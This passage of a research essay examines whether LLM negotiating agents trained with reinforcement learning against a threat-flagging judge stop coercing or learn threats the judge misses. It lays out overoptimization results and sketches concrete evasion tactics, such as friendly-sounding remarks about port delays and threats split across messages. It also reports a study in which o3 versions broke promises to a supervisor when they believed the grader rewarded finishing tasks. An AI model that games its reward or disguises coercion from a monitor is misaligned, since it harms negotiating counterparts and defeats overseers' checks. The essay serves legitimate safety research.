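# Training Negotiating Agents Against a Learned Judge of Threats: Will They Stop Coercing or Learn Coercion the Judge Misses?

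## Negotiating agents, threats and a judge used as reward

An AI negotiating agent is a language model that bargains on someone's behalf. It exchanges messages and offers with a counterpart, then either closes a deal or leaves. Some companies already use such agents. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that calls hotel managers for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, and asks them to lower their room prices. Developers can improve these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model plays out many negotiations and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward is profit alone and threats increase profit, the agents may learn to threaten.

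One possible remedy is to add a second model, a judge, that reads each negotiation and flags coercive threats. The developer then subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the judge flags a threat. The agents might stop using coercion, or they might learn forms of it that the judge does not recognize, and it is hard to predict which will happen.

### How a language model learns to negotiate

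Reinforcement learning needs a score for each negotiation, and haggling over a price supplies one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters to buy products drawn from Amazon price histories. Its opponent was a copy of the same model in the role of seller, which did not learn. The buyer has a private budget and the seller a private cost. At each turn the buyer writes some reasoning that the seller never sees, then a message, then a formal move such as an offer of $35. After at most six rounds the dialogue ends and the buyer receives its payoff, meaning what it gained from the negotiation itself:

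payoff = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

A buyer that pays its whole budget gets a payoff of 0, and one that pays only the seller's cost gets 1. Ending without a deal also gives 0, while an offer above the budget or a badly formatted turn gives −1. In one test case, the buyer had a $56 budget for a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and on its next turn offered the full $56, which left it nothing to gain. The trained model opened at $10 and settled at $30, for a payoff of 26/32.76, or about 0.79.

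Nobody gave that buyer examples of good haggling to copy. It learned through GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that compares several attempts at the same task. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, set out how it works for negotiators:

1. Take one situation, consisting of an item and the two private prices, and let the current policy negotiate it eight times. The policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing what to say and do. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the eight dialogues differ.
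2. Score each dialogue.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the dialogue's advantage.
4. Adjust the model so that the words it used in dialogues with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in dialogues with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much credit a single update can give for changing the probability of any one word.

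The cycle then repeats with new situations. Liu and colleagues used 64 products at a time with eight dialogues each, so each update drew on 512 negotiations, and they followed the buyer over about 60 updates. Comparing dialogues within a group is useful because some products leave far more room for bargaining than others, so a payoff that is excellent for one may be poor for another. Each dialogue gets only one number, so everything the agent said in a high-payoff dialogue becomes more likely, whether or not it helped.

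Repeated updates move the policy away from the starting model, and this change is usually measured by the KL divergence, in units called nats. The KL divergence is the average, over texts the trained policy produces, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting model. Two identical models have a divergence of 0. If the starting model produced one kind of dialogue one time in eight, and training makes the policy produce only that kind but changes nothing else, the divergence is ln 8, about 2.1 nats. If the starting model produced that kind one time in a thousand, the divergence is ln 1000, about 6.9 nats.

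Developers often subtract a multiple of this divergence from the training objective to keep the agent's language and general behaviour close to the original. The multiplier varies considerably. Bergemann and colleagues used 0.05 for their smaller model and 0.005 for their larger one. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, used 0.04 for sellers of four sizes, and Liu and colleagues used zero. The penalty does not guarantee natural speech. When Tabacof and Joglekar trained their smallest seller at ten times their standard learning rate, with the same KL penalty, it began 53% of its turns with "I appreciate".

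### Coercive threats and hard bargaining

A coercive threat is a proposal that makes refusing it worse for the target than if no proposal had been made. The situation without the proposal is the baseline. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the website s-risks.org, gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can wipe out all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she says she will do it unless he pays her $1,000. Without the proposal, Bob would have kept his $10,000, but now refusing may cost him all of it. Hard bargaining doesn't put the target in this position. When the buyer trained by Liu and colleagues says "I can go no higher. That's my best offer", a seller who refuses still has its product and is no worse off than if the two had never spoken. This is true even if the line is a bluff or wins the buyer most of the gains from trade. The essay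 points out that extortion and ordinary bargaining have the same payoff structure, so the distinction has to come from the baseline, and people disagree about which baseline is right.

In a made-up example used throughout, a seller and a buyer can create a surplus of 80 by trading, and an even split gives each of them 40. The seller also controls an unrelated shipment that the buyer is waiting for, and it can threaten to delay that shipment unless it gets 70 of the 80. A delay would cost the buyer 50. The buyer ends up with 10 if it gives in. If it refuses and the seller delays the shipment, the buyer ends up with −50 if the trade collapses, and with −10 even if the seller then agrees to an even split. A buyer that believes the threat therefore does best to accept the seller's demand.

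The seller could also demand the same 70 and say it will otherwise walk away. If the buyer refuses, it ends up at 0, the same as if there had been no negotiation. The demand is just as greedy and may well fail more often, but it is not a coercive threat.

In such a case, GRPO might sample eight dialogues with the payoff as the whole reward. Five end in an even split, two end without a deal, and in one the seller gets 70 by threatening the shipment. The average payoff is 33.75. The threatening dialogue has an advantage of about +1.67, each even split +0.29 and each failed negotiation −1.55. GRPO therefore reinforces the successful threat almost six times as strongly as any single even split.

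### The judge and the combined reward

There are two common ways to make a judge. In the first, people mark the coercive threats in a collection of negotiations, and the developer trains a classifier to reproduce their marks on dialogues it has not seen. The classifier usually gives a probability, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it counts as a flag.

The alternative is to give a general-purpose language model a written rule to apply. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between agents, contains such a rule for "threatening language". Three conditions must all hold: the agent states or implies bad consequences if its partner does not comply, its language is coercive or punitive or puts pressure on the partner, and the pressure aims to change what the partner does. The rule excludes neutral explanations of how the game works, firm statements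 of preference, and refusals without a threatened consequence. These exclusions serve much the same purpose as the baseline in the definition above. The condition on language is more worrying, because the rule could miss a threat made in a friendly tone, such as a seller mentioning that the shipment might be late.

Human labelling is also difficult, because a transcript may not show whether a statement is a threat. *Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a real conversation in which a debt collector warns that the debtor's record will go to the credit bureau after three days of delinquency. The debtor tells the collector not to use this as a threat. If the lender reports every late payer automatically, the collector has only described the baseline. If the collector would file the report only because this debtor refused to pay, the debtor has reason to call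 it a threat. The words are the same in both cases, so a labeller would need to know the lender's practice to tell them apart.

Once the developer has a judge, the combined reward is simple to write down:

reward = payoff − 100 × flag

The flag is 1 if the judge finds a coercive threat anywhere in the agent's side of the dialogue, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the penalty weight, which is 100 here. With this weight, a seller that makes the shipment threat and is flagged gets 70 − 100 = −30, well below the 40 from an even split. In the group of eight dialogues described above, a flag lowers the threatening dialogue's advantage from +1.67 to about −1.99, so training now makes the threat less likely.

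That is the calculation when the judge is right. What the developer wants is an agent that earns well without coercing anyone, and the training process has no direct access to whether coercion took place. It has only the flag. The combined reward is therefore a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the real aim. The true measure behind it is the gold standard, which in this example is the payoff minus 100 whenever the agent really did make a coercive threat. The two agree in some cases and come apart in others:

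| What the seller did | What the judge did | Proxy reward | Gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, no threat | No flag | 40 | 40 |
| Even split, no threat | Flag (false alarm) | −60 | 40 |
| Shipment threat | Flag | −30 | −30 |
| Shipment threat | No flag (miss) | 70 | −30 |

The missed threat has the highest proxy reward in the table, and the false alarm has the lowest. These errors need separate measures because a judge can make one rarely and the other often. The detection rate is the share of coercive threats of a given kind that the judge flags, and the miss rate is one minus that. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate moves that it flags. Lowering the probability threshold at which a classifier flags a move will generally catch more threats but also produce more false alarms.

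Even a low false alarm rate adds up over a dialogue. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of legitimate moves, and its errors are independent, an honest seller that makes six moves has about an 11% chance of being flagged at least once. Under the combined reward, this lowers its score by 11 points on average, more than a quarter of what it earns from an even split. If some honest phrases set off the judge more than others, agents will learn to avoid them, and a seller might say less often that it is prepared to walk away. When the judge misses a threat, training reinforces the behaviour that the developer added the judge to remove. Researchers call it overoptimization when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold standard falls.

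Even without a judge, the reward used in negotiation training can fail to match its designers' aim. Bergemann and colleagues rewarded their agents for well-formed moves, for consistency and for their share of the surplus. The surplus part of the reward was 0 both when an agent sensibly left a hopeless negotiation and when it accepted a deal at a loss. In negotiations where no good deal existed, their smaller model, playing the seller against its training opponent, accepted a losing deal 0.5% of the time before reinforcement learning and 4% of the time afterwards. They attribute the increase to a reward that favoured closing deals. The rates are small, and the larger model showed no such increase, but flaws in a learned judge are much harder to see than this one, which was in a formula that anyone could read.

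### What researchers have and have not tried

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that trains negotiators against a judge of coercive threats. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, published in November, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) define coercion as influence by threatening and imposing costs, and they know of no earlier work devoted to it among AI agents. They instructed existing models to coerce and prompted other models to record the threats, but they did not train any models. In their scheduling negotiations, agents told to coerce got their preferred meeting time in 53.5% of runs, against 2.7% for agents that negotiated normally. Another 44.7% of the coercive runs ended with no meeting, though these runs also had fewer turns in which to reach agreement.

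The nearest experiment is in debt collection. *EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a prompted model as a judge to score each creditor statement from 1 to 10, then trained a smaller negotiator to favour statements that scored above the average for their scenario. The judge's instructions penalize only empty threats and those likely to wreck the deal without strategic justification, and they give credit for demands backed by leverage such as escalation. In one published example, a creditor's turn scored about one standard deviation above average, partly because it invoked the legal stage of the case. Training with such a judge teaches an agent to apply pressure skilfully, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the judge penalizes coercion as such.

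Yang and colleagues trained a debt-collection agent on a weighted sum of two scores, one for the financial terms of the repayment agreement and one in which a language model rated the conversation for empathy, respect, transparency and communication. This is close to the combined reward, except that it rewards those qualities instead of penalizing threats. The difference matters because a collector can be respectful and entirely transparent while making a threat.

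Fliggy's agent is the example closest to commercial practice. Its training included a prompted judge that deducted points for bad conduct: 5 for continuing to press an upset hotel manager, 20 for offering services outside the agent's job, and 30 for treating silence as consent. These deductions and some automatic rule checks scaled the main reward up or down. Zeng and colleagues edited the judge's instructions when they saw the agent exploit the reward or skip steps. In a live test on 9,653 conversations, the agent reached agreement on 25% of its pricing requests, compared with 19% for the system it was meant to replace. So a judge of conduct can form part of the reward for a negotiator that works commercially. But the published instructions contain no item on threats, and the test did not measure coercion.

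Many developers leave judges out of training. Tabacof and Joglekar paid their sellers by a fixed formula and chose not to score individual turns, because that would require a judge or a rule of thumb, which would build in a strategy the agent ought to discover for itself. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), the instructions to the agents that made requests forbade threats, coercion and deception, but the agents were not trained with a penalty for breaking the ban. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) concerns the party under threat. A surrogate goal is an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what the agent's owner really cares about. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training for profit made bargaining agents less honest. It concludes that developers need careful reward shaping, outside constraints on honesty or explicit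 training against deception before they deploy such agents. These recommendations address lying, and nobody seems to have carried out the equivalent for threats.

The argument therefore has to rest on related experiments that trained negotiators for profit, used judges as rewards in other tasks, or penalized deception and cheating. Their relevance to threats depends on the details, especially whether the judge had to recognize something as dependent on context as a baseline. There are three main positions on what a developer should expect and do. The first is that hard optimization against the judge will produce agents whose coercion the judge does not recognize. The second is that a sufficiently accurate judge makes threats unprofitable, so agents trained against it stop making them. The third is that developers should keep the judge out of the reward, use it only to measure what the agents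 do, and find another way to remove the motive to threaten.

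## The case that agents will learn threats the judge misses

In the shipment example, the seller earns the highest reward by making a threat that the judge misses. Those who expect agents to learn undetected coercion argue that a learned judge will always miss some threats, and that reinforcement learning is very effective at finding them. Their evidence comes mainly from reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score the quality of new answers. Developers have used these scores to train chatbots for years. If they train a chatbot against the same reward model for long enough, its answers get worse, a problem called overoptimization.

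### The measurements on reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first extensive measurements of this effect. Finding when answers start getting worse requires measuring their true quality at many points in training, and human ratings on that scale cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers kept a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the 6-billion-parameter model.

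They optimized with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. It generates n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means stronger optimization. The KL divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

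With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One example used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With n = 100, it picked a rambling sentence about a tornado, which got almost four times the sponge's proxy score but a much lower gold score. At n = 30,000, however, it picked an answer about potholes whose gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. Results on single questions are erratic, and the regular rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

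Those averages fit two short formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

The logarithm is natural. The score is measured in standard deviations and is 0 for the starting model. Roughly, α describes how fast true quality improves with optimization, and β describes how strongly the proxy's flaws lower it. Each method has its own α and β.

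With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning, the gold score is 1 at d = 1 (1 nat). It peaks at 1.36 when d ≈ 2.72 (about 7.4 nats) and falls to about 0.98 by d = 5. At d ≈ 7.39 (about 55 nats) it returns to zero, which means the answers are no better than the untrained model's. A developer who watched only the proxy score would have seen it rise steadily throughout.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for the very start of training.

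### What delays the peak

Larger proxies did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, α stayed about the same for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as they grew. Small changes in β matter a lot. In the illustration above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. On these figures, a better judge lets a developer train much further before reaching the peak but does not remove it.

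More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of data mattered. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one that ties the useful amount of divergence to the number of comparisons.

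A threat judge that does well on a test set of transcripts may still do badly as a reward. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal test loss are equally robust, but *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. It also found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the trained policy's performance.

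A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable agent overoptimizes sooner. But the comparison covers only two sizes, and both models were very weak by present standards.

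Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to the reward didn't improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it carries over to negotiators, the KL penalties that Bergemann and colleagues and Tabacof and Joglekar used would limit how far an agent goes towards undetected threats, but would not steer it towards honest bargaining.

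They also calculated that if the developer retrains the proxy on fresh labels over k rounds of equal length, the gold score should rise by βd log k. In the illustration, four rounds would raise the score at d ≈ 7.39 from 0 to about 5.1. This very large gain rests on assumptions they did not test, such as that α and β stay the same from round to round.

The same rise and fall occurs in other set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found it in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The study trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Quality again rose and then fell as divergence increased, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted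 the results well. Many runs were at their best after a quarter of the data. Only the largest model trained with IPO, a method that aims for a fixed margin between good and bad answers, showed little or no decline. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that the decline is also common outside language models, in a wide range of simulated environments and reward functions.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

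This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the problem into four kinds, all of which could affect a judge of threats.

*Regressional* effects come from noise. If the proxy is the true goal plus random error, then choosing what scores best on the proxy partly means choosing errors that raise the score. Suppose a judge gives each dialogue a threat score that varies a little with irrelevant wording. The dialogues with the lowest scores will include some mild threats whose wording happened to lower their scores. If the goal and the noise are both normally distributed, and the goal's variance is four times the noise's, an answer whose proxy score is 2 above the mean will have a true score 1.6 above the mean on average. Gao and colleagues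 point out that noise of this sort can never make the gold score fall. It only makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, so something else must cause the decline.

The discount depends on large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if they are common enough, the highest proxy scores can come with worse true outcomes. In the shipment example, the combined reward usually contains no error, but when the judge misses a threat the error is 100 points, more than the whole surplus from trade. Unlike the errors in the paper's proof, this one has an upper limit, but training selects exactly the dialogues that contain it.

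*Extremal* effects arise when optimization takes the policy into situations unlike those in which the proxy was accurate. For example, a judge might be trained on short dialogues in which each threat is a single sentence. Trained sellers might then move to long dialogues, mentioning their control of the shipment in the third message and making their demand in the fifteenth. The judge's training data would contain no threats spread across messages like this. Gao and colleagues think extremal effects cause most of the decline in their gold scores. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes a similar view and argues that even unlimited data for training the reward model may not solve the problem, because the data come from the policy before it was optimized.

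*Causal* effects arise when the proxy relies on something that accompanies the goal but doesn't cause it. Agents that don't threaten may also tend to apologize and say thank you, so a judge can learn to treat politeness as evidence that an agent isn't making threats. Training can then lower the seller's threat score by making it more polite, even though it still threatens the shipment.

*Adversarial* effects require an agent that has its own aims and responds to the measure. A seller might work out that a judge checks its messages for threats, and phrase a threat so that the buyer understands it but the judge does not detect it. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiment to capture these effects, because their models were too weak for such strategies. They advised against extrapolating their formulas to models capable of them.

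*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% when trained to believe that it rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The late version's behavior therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, and more reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened this dependence. The experiment did not test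 whether a model can hide a threat from a judge, but it removes one reason for thinking that adversarial effects are only a problem for the future.

### From bad answers to hidden threats

None of these experiments involved threats, but the argument for applying them to negotiation is stronger than a loose analogy. Gao and colleagues rewarded their policy with the proxy score alone, so it gained from writing about tornadoes only because of the proxy's mistakes. A negotiating agent also receives its payoff from the negotiation, which a successful threat raises whether or not the judge notices. The reward for coercion therefore exists before the judge makes any mistakes, and each mistake lets the agent collect it.

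The combined reward has the structure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe in their account of the "cobra effect", in which an agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's measure. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. For the negotiating agent, the old goal is the payoff, and the added measure is the judge's penalty. The penalty makes recognized threats unprofitable, but the agent still gains from every other way of coercing its counterpart.

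Suppose that GRPO samples a group of eight dialogues containing four even splits, two failures to agree, one shipment threat that the judge flags and one that it misses. The proxy rewards for these outcomes are 40, 0, −30 and 70, and the group average is 25. The flagged threat gets an advantage of about −1.83 and the missed threat +1.5, three times that of an even split. The same update therefore makes the flagged threat less likely and the missed one more likely, even though both have the same effect on the buyer and differ only in whether the judge flags them.

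A high overall detection rate does little to stop agents from learning the threats a judge misses. A judge might catch 99% of the threats in its test set but miss every threat phrased as a worried remark about delays at the port. Such remarks may be rare in the test set because few people had thought of them. Once training starts, they earn the most reward, so agents make them more often. The judge's detection rate on the agents' threats then falls towards zero, even though its rate on the original test set is still 99%.

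*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this worry mathematically. In the model, people care about several features of the world, but the agent's reward depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one feature means having less of another. The paper proves that if optimization settles, it leaves every unrewarded feature at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could raise its reward by giving up a little of that feature to get more of a rewarded one. In one example, a system that recommends content is rewarded for advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not for diversity or the well-being of its users' community. Total value rises for a while, then falls below where it began.

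A negotiator's reward depends on its payoff and on avoiding threats that the judge recognizes, but not on the counterpart's freedom from all other coercion. If the agent can always profit by taking away a bit more of that freedom, the theorem implies that it will do so until none is left. Whether it always can is an empirical question. A seller can threaten to delay a shipment that a buyer urgently needs, but it has little to threaten if the buyer can go to ten other suppliers and depends on this seller for nothing else.

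A more recent theoretical result bears less directly on the question. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under conditions they consider natural, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe if it maximizes almost any fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want. A negotiator's payoff depends only on the outcome, but the theorem does not cover rewards from a judge that examines the agent's own messages, because such a judge evaluates actions. Their finding about capability still seems relevant. In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe, competence causes the harm, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results. The same may hold for threats, since a clumsy seller will seldom produce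 one that both works on the buyer and gets past the judge, while a skilled seller might do so regularly.

### What changes with a penalty and a payoff

Overoptimization should be milder against a judge that flags threats than against a reward model. A preference score has no natural ceiling, so a policy is always under pressure to raise it further, even by giving strange answers. Because a flag is binary, an agent that has stopped getting flags is under no further pressure from the judge to change. An agent trained only to avoid flags would probably end up saying harmless things, because they are easy to say and the judge passes nearly all of them.

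Adding the payoff to the reward restores the pressure to learn threats that the judge misses. A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose that an untrained seller reaches an even split in 70% of dialogues and no deal in 20%. In 9% it makes a threat that the judge always catches, in 1% it makes one that the judge always misses, and every threat succeeds. From the reward, the developer subtracts a multiplier times the KL divergence between the trained and untrained sellers. To find the best policy under this objective, one multiplies the starting probability of each kind of dialogue by e^(reward/multiplier) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller multiplier allows harder optimization.

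| KL multiplier | KL divergence (nats) | Share of missed threats | Average proxy reward | Average gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 1% | 26 | 25 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 4% | 39 | 34 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 22% | 46 | 24 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 85% | 66 | −20 |
| Close to 0 | 4.6 | 100% | 70 | −30 |

The judge helps at first. At a multiplier of 25, recognized threats have fallen from 9% to under 1%, equal splits have become more common, and the gold standard has risen by more than a third. With further optimization, missed threats come to dominate and the gold standard falls below where it started. A yes-or-no penalty can therefore produce the same rise and fall as a preference score, although here the gold standard stops falling at −30, while in the formulas above it falls without limit.

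The example assumes that missed threats make up 1% of what the seller does before training. If they start at one in 10,000, their share is only 5% at a multiplier of 5, but it reaches about three quarters at a multiplier of 3. In theory, then, rarity only delays the problem, but in a real training run it might prevent the problem, because GRPO can only reinforce dialogues it has sampled. Liu and colleagues trained their buyer on roughly 31,000 dialogues, and a threat that starts at one in a million would probably never have appeared. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines this limit with judges of mathematics.

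There is little direct evidence on how two rewards interact when an agent can exploit flaws in one of them. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. When they considered both together, quality peaked at different levels of the two rewards than it had for each alone. This suggests that developers can't learn how much optimization a judge of threats will withstand by testing it alone, because the limit changes when the negotiating agent is also rewarded for its payoff. But the study measured quality with other automatic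 scores, and its agent did not gain on one reward by evading the other, whereas the main concern with threats is that an agent will increase its payoff by making threats the judge misses.

Penalties can work well when the developer knows what the agent really did. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of cheating by models that train on automatically scored tasks, subtracted a fixed amount from a model's reward whenever it cheated. Larger penalties reduced the rate of cheating from 38% to 15% on a separate set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another, while legitimate performance kept improving. But the training process had access to whether the model had cheated, information that no developer has about coercion. The result suggests that subtracting a penalty is reasonable in itself. On the pessimistic view, the problem is entirely the coercion that the judge misses.

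Those misses may also be easier to repair in a penalty than in a preference score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested a method that looks for bad habits during training and adds a specific penalty for each. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and gave better answers than the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the same bad habits did not prevent the problem, and its accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. Perhaps a model can apply a narrow rule against one trick more easily than a slightly improved sense of overall quality. That favours a judge devoted to threats. But the method cannot penalise a bad habit until it has appeared and been noticed. Formulaic writing is easy to notice in a transcript, while a coercive remark about port delays may look like ordinary business conversation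 to everyone except the buyer.

The argument is weakest where it relies on the buyer understanding a threat that the judge misses. A tornado answer only has to fool the proxy, but an undetected threat has to get past the judge and still frighten its target. If the target is a language model that understands the threat from the text alone, a judge of similar ability could presumably understand it too. The argument is therefore strongest when the target knows something the judge doesn't. For example, the buyer may know that it has a shipment outstanding, or remember that the last customer who refused this seller got its goods three weeks late. The seller may then be able to threaten it without any wording a judge could object to. If both sides learn during training, the seller may even come to punish refusals that follow a certain harmless phrase, and the buyer may learn what the phrase means.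 That could not happen in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, because the opponent did not learn. The experiment does leave open the simpler case, where the buyer's private instructions mention the shipment and the judge sees only the transcript.

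## The case that a good enough judge produces agents that do not threaten

When researchers trained language models against reward models, quality rose before it fell. Those who expect a judge to work rely on the early gains. They can accept that enough training against any learned judge would produce threats it misses, because no developer has to train that much. On this view, a better judge lets training go further before it does harm, and it can miss some threats as long as it catches enough that a seller does better by bargaining honestly.

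### When a threat stops paying

In the shipment example, a successful threat brings the seller 70 and an even split brings 40. If the judge flags shipment threats at a rate p, and each flag subtracts 100, the threat earns 70 − 100p on average. That is below 40 whenever p exceeds 0.3, so a judge that misses almost 70% of shipment threats can still make them a bad strategy. Training might not suppress them at once, because GRPO compares each dialogue with its group's average, and failed negotiations pull that average below 40. But even splits would become more common faster than threats would. As even splits came to dominate, the average would rise above what threats earn, and training would then suppress threats.

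The judge will also flag some honest dialogues. If f is the share of honest dialogues that it flags, and λ is the penalty weight, the seller's average rewards are

threat: 70 − λp

even split: 40 − λf

and threats stop paying when

p − f > 30/λ

The extra profit of 30 assumes that a threat always works. If buyers gave in only 80% of the time and the seller otherwise got nothing, a threat would bring in 56 on average. The extra profit would then be 16, and at a weight of 100 the share of threats the judge catches would need to be only 16 percentage points above its false alarm rate.

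Economists derived the same condition for crime decades ago. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, credit the basic model to Gary Becker and the version with both kinds of judicial error to Ivan Png. A fine deters a crime if

fine/gain > 1/(1 − ε₁ − ε₂)

where ε₁ is the chance of convicting an innocent person and ε₂ the chance of acquitting a guilty one. Putting λ for the fine, 30 for the gain, f for ε₁ and 1 − p for ε₂ gives the condition for threats. For anyone who cares only about average outcomes, a false conviction weakens deterrence as much as a false acquittal, because it takes away part of the reason for staying honest. In laboratory experiments where people could steal from each other, Rizzolli and Stanca found that false convictions did more damage, which ordinary attitudes to risk could explain. Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so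 the symmetric result should apply to trained agents. Deterrence may even work more reliably on them than on people, who often don't know how likely they are to get caught. An agent that goes through tens of thousands of negotiations meets the penalty at its true rate.

It is tempting to make up for a weak judge with a heavy penalty. With a false alarm rate of 2% per dialogue, the condition gives these figures:

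| Penalty weight λ | Detection rate above which threats stop paying | Average reward of an honest seller |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 39 |
| 100 | 32% | 38 |
| 300 | 12% | 34 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 20 |
| 2,000 | 3.5% | 0 |

At a penalty weight of 1,000, a judge that catches one threat in 15 is good enough to deter threats, but false alarms cut the expected payoff of honest bargaining from 40 to 20. At 2,000, an honest seller does no better by bargaining than by leaving immediately without being flagged. These figures assume that the 2% false-alarm rate applies to a whole dialogue. If it applies to each of six moves instead, the chance of flagging an honest dialogue, f, is about 11%. Honest bargaining then earns about −74 at a weight of 1,000, so the seller would learn to avoid negotiating.

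A heavy penalty also obscures the other differences in reward that the agent should learn from. In a group of five even splits, two failures to agree and one flagged threat, GRPO with a penalty weight of 100 gives each even split an advantage of +0.73 and each failure −0.83. At a weight of 1,000, the threat's reward is so low that the failures are above the group's average too. Each failure then has an advantage of +0.29, not far below the +0.41 of an even split. Because that advantage is positive, this update makes failing to agree more likely.

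### The threat the judge catches least often

Opponents of this view reply that p varies with the type of threat. Suppose the judge catches 99.5% of familiar threats but only 10% of the worried remarks about port delays. If port remarks make up 5% of the threats in the test set, the overall detection rate is still 95%, three times what the deterrence condition seems to require. But a port remark earns the seller 70 − 100 × 0.1 = 60, which is 50% more than an even split, so training moves the seller towards port remarks. Deterrence therefore depends on the detection rate for the least detected threat that the agent can learn to make.

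The developer could raise the weight λ. At a false alarm rate of 2%, port remarks earn less than honesty once λ exceeds 375. A weight of 375 takes 7.5 from an honest seller's reward of 40, which may be acceptable. But if the judge flags port remarks no more often than honest dialogues (p − f ≤ 0), no weight is high enough, because raising λ lowers the reward for honesty at least as fast as the reward for the threat.

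This reply seems right, but it doesn't settle the matter, because developers have some control over which threats the agent can reach and how long the judge's weak spots last.

### Keeping missed threats out of reach

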